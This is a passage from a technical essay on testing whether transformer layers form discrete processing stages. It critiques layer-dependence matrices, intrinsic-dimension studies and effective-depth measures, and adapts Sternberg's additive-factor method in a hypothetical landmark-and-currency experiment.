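Strong entries near the diagonal are not enough to show a stage. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) found that, in the GPT-2 models and a small Qwen model, the layers just before a given layer supply a disproportionate share of the inputs that determine its MLP neurons' activations. This produces a band along the diagonal even in a network with no stage boundaries. The same study found that some layers consistently contribute more than others, which would add bright rows to the matrix but no blocks.

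A test for boundaries therefore has to compare pairs of layers that are equally far apart. For a cut after layer $c$, let $P_c$ be the pairs that straddle it ($s \le c < \ell$), and let $\bar D_{\ell-s}$ be the average entry at the distance $\ell-s$. One possible score is

$$B(c)=\frac{1}{|P_c|}\sum_{(s,\ell)\in P_c}\left(\bar D_{\ell-s}-D(s,\ell)\right)$$

which is positive when the pairs across the cut depend on each other less than other pairs at the same distance. In network A, the entries for layers two apart are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.1, with an average of 0.1. Both pairs that straddle the cut after layer 3 have an entry of 0, so its score at this distance is 0.1. The cuts after layers 2 and 4 score −0.05 and 0.05. In network B, all three scores are within 0.005 of zero.

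The boundary in network A appears only in the links that skip a layer. The link from layer 3 to layer 4 is stronger than the average link between neighbours, so a test of neighbouring layers alone would have missed the boundary. As with the peak of a curve, the researcher should choose the cut on one set of prompts and test it on another.

### The second half of the network

Csordás and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They repeated the main experiments on other Llama 3.1 models and on Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each entry in their matrices is the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because they expected the model might use some late layers only rarely.

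Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changed the outputs of later layers, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for the model's predictions, so they affect the next word mostly directly, rather than through other layers.

In a second experiment, they skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a late layer has fewer attention layers above it to carry its output to later tokens. But a layer in the middle still has half the network above it, so this can't explain a drop that begins there.

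Three other measures changed at about the same depth. Each layer's addition became smaller relative to the stream. The additions began to point in the same direction as the stream, after mostly pointing against it through much of the first half. The logit lens's predictions began to match the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half gathers information and may build on intermediate results, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the current word.

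They also conclude that deeper models use their extra layers to do the same kind of computation in smaller steps. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The later layers also did not become more important for harder maths problems or for questions that require more steps. They trained linear maps between only one pair of models, and they note that their results may not hold for other kinds of model.

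This is better evidence for a boundary than any single curve, but it does not divide the network into two stages. Layers within a stage should depend on one another, and those in the second half hardly do. Such weak dependence also doesn't fit the toy model of gradual refinement, in which skipping a layer makes every later layer add 25% more, so the skipped layer's whole row in the skip matrix is 0.25. If the measured entries are well below 0.25, the late layers are closer to independent contributors that each add a share.

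The first half is a better candidate for a stage, but direct removal gave scattered bright spots instead of a solid block, and Csordás and colleagues point out that the interacting layers are not necessarily close together. Several operations that overlap in depth would produce this pattern.

The drop at the middle may also arise partly because late layers add smaller vectors to the residual stream. Removing a smaller vector changes the input to later layers less, regardless of how they use it. Dividing each entry by the effect of removing a random vector of the same length could correct for this. Because each entry is a maximum, neighbouring entries may also come from different tokens in different problems, and a block in the matrix may not exist for any single prompt. The boundary score should therefore use a separate matrix for each prompt.

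The boundary isn't universal either. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently and accumulate information until about layer 40, where a single layer combined most of what earlier layers had written. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) ran the same skip experiment on protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. Late layers again had little effect on later computation, but the models that do not generate sequences in order also had a low-effect region among the early layers.

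### Dependence among three or more layers

A matrix of pairs can miss dependence that involves more than two layers. If layers 9 and 14 each give layer 20 a copy of the city, and either copy is enough, then $D(9,20)$ and $D(14,20)$ are both zero, even though layer 20 needs at least one of the copies.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate what a group of layers computes only when all of them are present. They run every subset of the group and skip the rest. For two layers followed by a third, the joint component is

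$$U = u_3(\text{both}) - u_3(\text{first only}) - u_3(\text{second only}) + u_3(\text{neither})$$

where each term is what the third layer writes when those earlier layers are present. With two spare copies of the city, this is $1-1-1+0=-1$, so the joint component reveals the redundancy. If the third layer needs both inputs, for example a country from one layer and the request for its currency from another, it is $1-0-0+0=1$. The joint component for a pair starts with both layers absent and adds them, so it would miss this second case, since neither input alone changes what the third layer writes. Direct removal from the full stream would detect it.

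They measured groups of two to six adjacent layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, and divided the length of the joint component by the length of the last layer's normal output. For groups of six layers, training raised the ratio from 0.02 to 1.40 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.03 to 0.37 in Amber 7B. The ratio increased for every model and every group size, so the layers of a trained network do more together than they would with random weights.

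The components also affect the model's behaviour. Deleting the joint component of three layers in Pythia 6.9B multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by an average of 809, compared with 2.0 for deleting a random vector of the same length. But the difference was often much smaller. For six layers in the same model, the factors were 1,253 for the joint component and 898 for the random vector, and for three layers in Amber they were 1.8 and 1.05.

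Large components may arise partly because trained layers work badly when neighbouring layers are missing. The formula for six layers combines 32 outputs of the last layer, 31 of them computed with at least one earlier layer skipped. Kim and Lim acknowledge that skipping layers creates states that never occur in normal use. They tested joint components mainly in adjacent layers, so their results show that neighbouring layers work together but not how far this extends. In a small Pythia model, the strongest components were concentrated in a band of early interior layers, but the band's edges weren't tested.

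### A proposed middle stage for abstract reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that the outer layers of a language model mainly preserve and route information, while a middle stage turns words into abstract relations. They studied Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, mostly on GSM8K problems.

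Their four intervention maps use nearly the same measure as Csordás and colleagues:

- Full ablation skips a layer while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the answer.
- Prefill-only ablation skips it only while the model reads the prompt.
- Circuit localization removes the layer's contribution directly from a later layer's input.
- Future-position localization does the same but counts only the change at later tokens.

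In all four, removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes in later layers.

This shows that influence is concentrated in the middle layers, but a stage must also have boundaries. If layers 12 to 20 strongly affect every later layer, their rows in the map stay bright up to the last layer. A stage would produce a block whose columns also stop, or narrow to a few links, near layer 20. Zhang and colleagues compare how bright the rows are but don't test where the columns change, so their maps can't distinguish a stage from a run of generally influential layers.

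Their descriptions of the other models make a single stage less likely. In Llama, heads that combine information alternate with heads that preserve it, and in Gemma the influential layers are in several separate regions. They respond that the stage need not be contiguous and may be defined by its function instead of a fixed range of layers. That is a reasonable hypothesis about specialized components, but it removes the boundaries that distinguish a stage from overlapping operations.

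They report the same qualitative pattern in all five models, which in practice means that the strongest signals lie away from the outermost layers. This is easy to satisfy by chance. If it means that the peaks lie in the middle two thirds of the network, five peaks placed at random would all fall there about one time in eight.

The maps from Zhang and colleagues also differ from those of Csordás and colleagues, who found strong effects throughout the first half of Qwen 3 8B and 14B. One reason may be how the two groups combine results across tokens. For their two ablation maps, Zhang and colleagues describe averaging a layer's output over the sequence before measuring the change. If skipping a layer shifts a later layer's output in one direction at half the tokens and equally in the opposite direction at the others, the average doesn't change and the entry is zero. Early layers may have many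 such token-specific effects, which taking the maximum change over tokens would preserve.

### What the middle layers write

The argument that the middle layers do something abstract rests on other evidence. Zhang and colleagues built word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA from two vocabularies with no words in common, for instance "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear probe to recognize the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe read only what each layer added to the residual stream, so it couldn't pick up a pattern that earlier layers had left there. It was most accurate in the middle layers, where a second probe was less accurate at identifying individual words.

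This is the paper's best evidence for what the layers do, though a layer may repeat a pattern already present in an earlier one. The evidence also comes from a different task than the influence maps, which use maths problems. The claim that the same layers turn words into relations during mathematical reasoning therefore depends on the two results occurring at similar depths.

A supporting comparison measured how similarly each layer arranges the sequences from the two vocabularies, using CKA, the similarity measure that Lad and colleagues used to compare layers. The patterns include three-word ones such as ABA and four-word ones such as ABAB, so part of the similarity could come from length, a cue that was removed from the probing experiment but not from the CKA comparison.

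They also gave each attention head a score that is high when its activity and that of other heads together carry information that neither carries alone. Removing the highest-scoring heads first lowered accuracy on GSM8K faster than removing heads at random. But the high-scoring heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the comparison may only show that middle-layer heads matter more. Removing random heads from the same layers would test this.

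### A rise and a fall in intrinsic dimension

Zhang and colleagues also report that the intrinsic dimension of the model's states drops in the middle layers, which they take as a sign that the model compresses words into abstract rules. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points near any one of them. A crumpled sheet of paper lies in three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. A language model's states are vectors of several thousand numbers, but they typically vary locally in only a few dozen ways.

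Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers, and they associate this peak with abstraction. They tested five 32-layer models of similar size. In four, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

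Both groups estimated dimension from the distances between a point and its neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so the 64th-nearest neighbour is about $2^{1/d}$ times as far away as the 32nd. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Cheng and colleagues used such ratios and chose the neighbourhood size at which the estimate stopped changing, while Zhang and colleagues used a fixed neighbourhood of 20 points.

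A more important difference is which states the studies used as points. Cheng and colleagues took the state at the last token of 20-word passages from books, web text and Wikipedia, in samples of 10,000, so each point represented a different text. Zhang and colleagues took the states at successive tokens while the model answered 50 maths problems, with at most 30 tokens per answer. Each state has up to 29 others from the same answer, so all 20 of its nearest neighbours could come from that answer. The estimate may therefore describe how the state changes as the model writes one solution, rather than how the model represents different solutions.

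The two curves could therefore both be right. A model might use many dimensions to tell texts apart but few to move through a calculation. The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the two groups tested closely related models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Cheng and colleagues found that dimension falls after its peak and often rises slightly again near the last layer, so part of the fall that Zhang and colleagues observed might be the valley between two peaks. Applying both methods to both kinds of text in one model would show which difference matters.

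The interpretations conflict. If a rise and a fall in dimension both count as signs of abstraction, almost any change in the middle layers would confirm it. A control by Cheng and colleagues makes it especially doubtful that a fall indicates abstraction. When they shuffled the words of their texts, the dimension stayed low in every layer, so a low dimension can mean that the model has extracted little structure from the text. They discuss a similar disagreement with earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, who found semantic information emerging while dimension fell, and suggest that differences in method may be partly responsible.

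Cheng and colleagues also argue that the model undergoes a phase transition instead of refining its representations gradually. But they define the edges of the phase by a convention that would give edges to any smooth hump. The phase ends at the nearest inflection point after the maximum, and it begins at the last layer before the maximum where the curve is at least as high as at that end point.

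### How well different measures agree

Probes provide the clearest agreement between the two groups. In Cheng and colleagues' models, information about sentence length and individual words declined around the peak, while probes for scrambled word order and implausible sentences reached nearly their best accuracy. This resembles the shift from words to patterns that Zhang and colleagues found. Probe accuracy on the more abstract tasks then stayed about level, so it shows where the information becomes available but not where a stage would end.

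Different measures agree less about the depth of a transition. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the analyses of Csordás and colleagues on Qwen 2.5 models. They defined the transition in three ways, as the layer where additions start to reinforce the stream, where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, or where more than 30% of the lens's top five words match the final ones. In the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM8K, these definitions gave relative depths of 0.73, 0.91 and 0.94, a spread of 13 layers.

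The last two definitions assign a position to any curve that crosses the threshold, even one that changes smoothly. They can also be unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second definition put the transition at 0.75 on a set of everyday-language questions and at 0.07 on GSM8K. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. Their results are better evidence for a broad change in the second half of these networks than for a boundary at a particular layer.

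Layers with similar representations can depend on one another less than dissimilar layers do. Lad and colleagues treated blocks of similar layers as support for separate stages, but Kim and Lim found that layers with more similar representations tended to have smaller joint components, with negative correlations in all seven models (−0.19 to −0.66). *From Words to Amino Acids* likewise found high similarity in the regions where skipping a layer had little effect. Depth may explain part of this relation, since late layers could be both similar and weakly connected for the same reason. Still, a block in a similarity plot may well contain layers that barely depend on one another.

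Neither measure reliably predicts the effect of removing layers. In Amber, removing the two adjacent layers that looked safest to remove by similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the two that looked riskiest raised it only to 26.9. The joint component ranked blocks better in Amber but failed in Pythia 1B. There, removing layers 1 and 2, the pair with the smallest joint component, raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the largest raised it to 90.6. Layers 1 and 2 evidently matter a great deal even though they depend little on each other. Showing that a range of layers is a stage therefore requires measuring both its importance to the output and the dependence among its layers.

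## Testing for stages by changing the task

Most experiments on layers keep the task fixed and intervene on the network. A researcher can also make one part of the task harder and see which layers that affects. Psychologists used this approach long before language models existed, because they usually had no way to intervene on the parts of a mind. They measured a person's reaction time, the total time between a question and the answer, and wanted to know whether the processing in between happened in stages.

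### The additive-factor method

In 1868 Donders estimated how long a mental step takes by timing two tasks, one of which seemed to need that step in addition, and subtracting. The subtraction assumes that adding a step leaves the others unchanged, and it doesn't test this. Saul Sternberg's additive-factor method, which he published in 1969, keeps to one task and varies its difficulty instead. If a task consists of stage A followed by stage B, factor $F$ lengthens only A and factor $G$ lengthens only B, then

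$$RT(F,G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G)$$

If $F$ alone adds 50 milliseconds and $G$ alone adds 80, both together should add 130. If they add 180, the two factors probably affect at least one stage in common. The researcher has to test all four combinations, since the prediction is about how the effects combine.

*Timing the Brain* describes how Dehaene divided the task of deciding whether a number is above or below five into identifying the number, comparing it with five, choosing a response and checking for errors. He varied the first step by writing "3" or "three", the second by using numbers close to five or far from it, and the third by asking people to respond with their dominant or other hand. The effects of these changes on reaction time were additive.

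For reaction times, this pattern is evidence against parallel operations. If A takes 300 milliseconds and B takes 400, running them in parallel takes 400 milliseconds, so adding 50 milliseconds to A doesn't change the total. *A Critical Path Generalization of the Additive Factor Method* (Schweickert, 1978) extended the method to tasks that mix serial and concurrent operations, where the effects of such factors generally interact.

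### Separate modifiability

The additive-factor method is one application of a principle that Sternberg (2001) sets out in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*. Two operations, A and B, are separate modules if a researcher can change each without changing the other. To show this, the researcher finds one factor that influences A but not B, and another that influences B but not A.

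The test depends on what the researcher can measure. A pure measure reflects only one of the operations. Sternberg's simplest example comes from Roberts, who in 1981 trained rats to press a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, the rats pressed faster and faster until about the expected time and then slowed down. When Roberts moved the food from 20 to 40 seconds, the peak came 20 seconds later, but its height hardly changed (−1.3 presses a minute, with a standard error of 2.5). When he raised the share of trials with food from 0.2 to 0.8, the peak rose by 42 presses a minute, but its time shifted by only about a second. The time of the peak seems to reflect an internal clock, and its height seems to reflect a separate process that controls the rate of pressing.

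All four results are necessary. If Roberts had changed only when the food came, the height might have stayed the same because nothing could alter it. The second factor did change the height, which rules out that explanation.

A composite measure, such as reaction time, contains contributions from several operations, so the researcher also needs a combination rule for how they make up the total. The durations of successive stages add, but probabilities may multiply, and the same data can look additive on one scale but not another. Sternberg therefore accepts additivity as evidence only if a plausible mechanism would produce it on that scale. He would not be interested in factors whose effects add on the square root of reaction time, because no plausible mechanism works that way.

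### Cascades and single processes

The best-known objection to the method is that additive reaction times don't require one stage to finish before the next begins. In the cascade model that McClelland proposed in 1979 and Ashby later developed, each process passes on partial results as soon as it has any. Two factors still have roughly additive effects in this model if they change the rates of different processes, and they tend to interact if they change the rate of the same process.

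Coltheart (2011), in *Methods for modular modelling*, points out that cascaded models are popular and divide the mind into modules, but are by definition not stage models. He asks how useful a method designed for stages can be to people who work with cascaded models. He regards the method as complementary to cognitive neuropsychology, because both are ways of trying to discover the parts of cognitive systems.

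Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, replies that in all the rival models, additivity still comes from distinct processes that the factors influence selectively. Additivity therefore remains evidence for two processes, but it is weaker evidence that one finishes before the other starts. More detailed data can sometimes settle whether one does finish first. In 1993 Roberts and Sternberg compared a stage model with a cascade model and a third rival on five data sets, using the spread of reaction times as well as their averages, and rejected all but the stage model.

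Stafford and Gurney made a stronger objection in 2011. They had found that the effects of two factors add in the Stroop task, where people name the colour in which a word is printed. The factors were the colour's saturation and whether the word named the same colour. Stafford and Gurney argued that a model with a single process could also produce this result, and concluded that the method's assumptions were untenable. Sternberg answered that he had never claimed that additivity implies stages, only that it raises confidence in them, as any successful prediction does for a theory.

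He also doubted that the single-process model gives additive effects. Additivity requires the delay from a conflicting word, compared with a neutral one, to be the same at every level of saturation, but the model's simulated delays at five levels were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in arbitrary units. The model also assumed that a pale colour slows the reading of the word. This is implausible because reading probably depends mainly on brightness contrast, which was constant.

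Ruling out that model still leaves the general worry that a single module could produce additive effects. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, shows that this happens easily if the module responds to a weighted sum of the two factors. He concludes that additivity on one measure gives no information about the number of modules. An interaction is also uninformative, because a single module that responds nonlinearly can produce one. Sternberg and Henson agree that additivity does not imply modules, but they differ over how seriously to take the single-module alternative. Its plausibility depends on the system. A process whose duration is a weighted sum of unrelated difficulties is a somewhat contrived explanation, but a layer that adds up evidence from different sources is not.

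Henson's solution is to use at least two measures. If a single module produces both measures, and each rises or falls steadily with the module's output, they must rank the experimental conditions in the same order or in opposite orders. Any other pattern is evidence for more than one module.

### Two peaks and two tasks

Neuropsychologists make a similar argument from double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to another region impairs task 2 but not task 1. A layer-sensitivity curve for one task cannot show a double dissociation, even if it has two peaks. If ablating layer 6 and ablating layer 22 both hurt performance, the curve shows only that the model needs both layers for that task. A double dissociation would require a second task and a result such as layer 6 mattering for geography but not arithmetic, while layer 22 matters for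 arithmetic but not geography.

Sternberg thinks that even a genuine double dissociation reveals little about the parts of either task, because the researcher compares two whole processes and needs a theory of each. Comparing tasks can also lead to a different conclusion than changing one task. Sleep deprivation impairs performance on so many tasks that some researchers inferred a general effect on all thinking. Sanders and colleagues varied the difficulty of steps within one task and found that lack of sleep affected identifying the stimulus but not choosing the response. Perhaps every task includes some perception, so that an effect on perception alone looks general when researchers compare tasks.

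Researchers also disagree about whether double dissociations require separate parts. Sternberg cites Plaut's claim that damaging an artificial network without modules can produce double dissociations, and Bullinaria and Chater's reply that this happens only in fairly small networks.

### What carries over to a residual stream

Sternberg and his critics wrote about people and animals. None of them applied this reasoning to transformers, so doing so here is an extrapolation, and the numbers below are illustrations.

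The most obvious difference is that a transformer has no reaction time in the relevant sense, because it runs through the same layers to produce the next word however hard the prompt is. Depth takes the place of time, since layer 14 finishes before layer 15 begins, but operations could still overlap, as in a cascade. One operation could build up its result from layer 6 to layer 14 while another starts using the partial result at layer 9.

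The researcher therefore needs a different composite measure and a rule for how contributions to it combine. The logit difference is a promising candidate because the architecture makes the layers' direct contributions to it add, apart from the final rescaling. Sternberg discusses a similar measure, the voltage that electrodes record on the scalp. By the laws of physics, voltages from different sources in the brain add, but he hesitates to infer separate processes from additive effects on voltage alone. We know too little about brain circuits to say how often two factors that act on the same process would have additive effects.

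The same difficulty is worse in a residual stream. Suppose one change to a prompt lowers the logit difference by 2, another lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 3. At least three arrangements fit:

- Layers 9 and 20 each add their own evidence for the answer, and neither reads what the other wrote.
- Two stages run in sequence, and the later one adds a fixed amount to whatever the earlier one has left in the stream.
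- A single layer adds up both kinds of evidence, as in Henson's example.

Additive effects on reaction times at least favour serial over parallel operations, but the same is not true of logits. A logit is a sum, so parallel contributions to it add by default.

A stage that depends on an earlier one may break additivity. Suppose the currency's logit is the product of how strongly layer 8 writes the country and how strongly layer 13 writes the currency. If those strengths are 4 and 2, the logit is 8. Halving either strength lowers it by 4, but halving both lowers it by 6, rather than the 8 expected under additivity. Someone who applied the additive-factor method to these logits would wrongly conclude that the two changes affect the same stage.

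Success rates suit serial steps better. If the model answers correctly only when it both identifies the country and retrieves the currency, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = P_A \times P_B$$

Schweickert used a rule of this kind in 1985 to explain why factors have multiplicative effects on the proportion of correct human responses. Suppose the model gets nearly all easy prompts right, 80% of those with a harder first step, and 50% of those with a harder second step. If the steps are separate, it should get about 40% right when both are harder. Subtracting the two drops in accuracy would instead give about 30%.

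The product holds only if failures at the two steps are uncorrelated. If every prompt that fails the first step would also fail the second, the success rate is 0.5, and if no prompt would fail both, it is 0.3. Mixing well-known and obscure subjects within one condition can easily create such a correlation.

Parallel contributions can also produce success rates that appear to multiply, as they would with serial steps. If the model chooses between two answers and each change subtracts a fixed amount from the same logit difference, the odds of a correct answer multiply instead of the probabilities. When the success rate is 0.95 with no changes, 0.76 with only the first and 0.475 with only the second, serial steps predict 0.38 with both, while parallel contributions predict 0.13. But when those three rates are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.025, both accounts predict about 0.02. The test therefore needs prompts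 that the unaltered model usually gets right.

An experiment on human vision shows that data can distinguish the two rules. In 1971 Sachs and colleagues asked observers whether they could see faint patterns of stripes, one pattern alone or two superimposed. If separate detectors respond to the two patterns, the probability of missing both is the product of the probabilities of missing each. If a single detector sums them, the odds multiply. In Sternberg's reanalysis, the first rule fitted when the spacing of the stripes differed by a factor of two or more, and the second fitted when the spacings were close. Sternberg thinks one module can easily explain additive effects on log-odds, and he knows of no plausible pair of modules that would produce them. In a transformer, any two layers that write separately to the residual stream are such a pair.

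### An experiment with two task changes and two layer bands

A researcher might suspect that, for the prompt "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the", layers 6 to 9 identify the country and layers 11 to 14 retrieve its currency. To test this, she can vary how famous the landmark is and how well known the currency is. The Eiffel Tower and the lesser-known Château de Chenonceau are both in France, which uses the euro, and Angkor Wat and the lesser-known Banteay Srei are both in Cambodia, which uses the riel. She collects many prompts for each of the four combinations. These changes make a step harder without adding or removing one, as Sternberg requires.

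She then weakens one band at a time, for instance by moving each layer's output 30% of the way towards its average over other prompts. She avoids complete ablation because it might remove an operation instead of making it less reliable. Sternberg's article recommends the same combination of damage and task changes for studying brain lesions.

If the bands are separate stages, weakening layers 6 to 9 should do extra harm when the landmark is obscure but should not depend on the currency. Weakening layers 11 to 14 should do extra harm when the currency is little known but should not depend on the landmark. The results might look like this, with the share of the original success rate that remains in brackets:

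| Prompt | Unaltered | Layers 6–9 weakened | Layers 11–14 weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous landmark, well-known currency | 1.00 | 0.90 (90%) | 0.90 (90%) |
| Obscure landmark, well-known currency | 0.80 | 0.40 (50%) | 0.72 (90%) |
| Famous landmark, little-known currency | 0.50 | 0.45 (90%) | 0.20 (40%) |
| Obscure landmark, little-known currency | 0.40 | 0.20 (50%) | 0.16 (40%) |

The best evidence is in the two middle rows. Weakening the earlier band hurts the obscure landmark prompt more than the little-known currency prompt, and weakening the later band does the opposite. But both hurt the last type of prompt more than the first. The two sets of percentages therefore rank the prompts neither in the same order nor in opposite orders, and by Henson's argument a single quantity such as overall difficulty can't explain them.

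Several results would count against separate stages. If weakening either band did more harm on every harder prompt type, difficulty alone could explain the table, since a small disturbance can make a model fail on a prompt it barely gets right. If both bands were sensitive only to the landmark, they would probably belong to one operation, and the researcher would have to look for currency retrieval elsewhere. If weakening either band removed the same share of correct answers from all four prompt types, the damage would be general and would not show what either band does.

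A failed prediction is less conclusive than a successful one, because the two changes may have been poorly chosen. An obscure landmark might lead layers 6 to 9 to write the correct country only weakly, which would make the later band's job harder even if the bands' functions didn't overlap. Sternberg distinguishes an operation from the information it works on, and recommends measuring the operation. The researcher could follow this advice by replacing what layers 6 to 9 add on the Chenonceau prompt with what they add on the Eiffel Tower prompt. If weakening layers 11 to 14 still did extra harm on the Chenonceau prompt, those layers would probably depend on the landmark in some other way. She should also ablate layers jointly, since a band may seem to do nothing when ablated alone if other layers can do its job.

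The prediction also includes equalities, such as 90% for both types of currency when she weakens layers 6 to 9, and a noisy experiment can make almost any two numbers look equal. With 100 prompts of each type, the standard error of the difference between the two percentages is about 5 points, so she could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. For brain imaging, Sternberg suggests accepting that a factor has no effect only if the apparent effect is small, perhaps a tenth of the effects the hypothesis predicts. The predicted effects here are 40 and 50 points, so the limit would be about 4.5 points. Getting the standard error down to 2 points would take about 700 prompts of each type, and it may be hard to find that many obscure landmarks.

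Even a perfect table would not show that the stages are contiguous. Sternberg notes that reaction times alone cannot distinguish A followed by B from the sequence A, B, A, B. Likewise, if the country depended on layers 6 and 12 and the currency on layers 9 and 14, weakening each pair could give the same table. The researcher could instead weaken each layer separately and plot two curves, one for the extra harm on obscure landmarks and one for the extra harm on little-known currencies. If the stages are discrete, the first curve should be high only in layers 6 to 9 and the second only in layers 11 to 14. If the operations overlap, the high points of the two curves will be interleaved, and if every layer just refines the answer, the curves should have much the same shape. A dependence matrix for the same prompts would show whether the later band relies on the earlier one or works alongside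 it.
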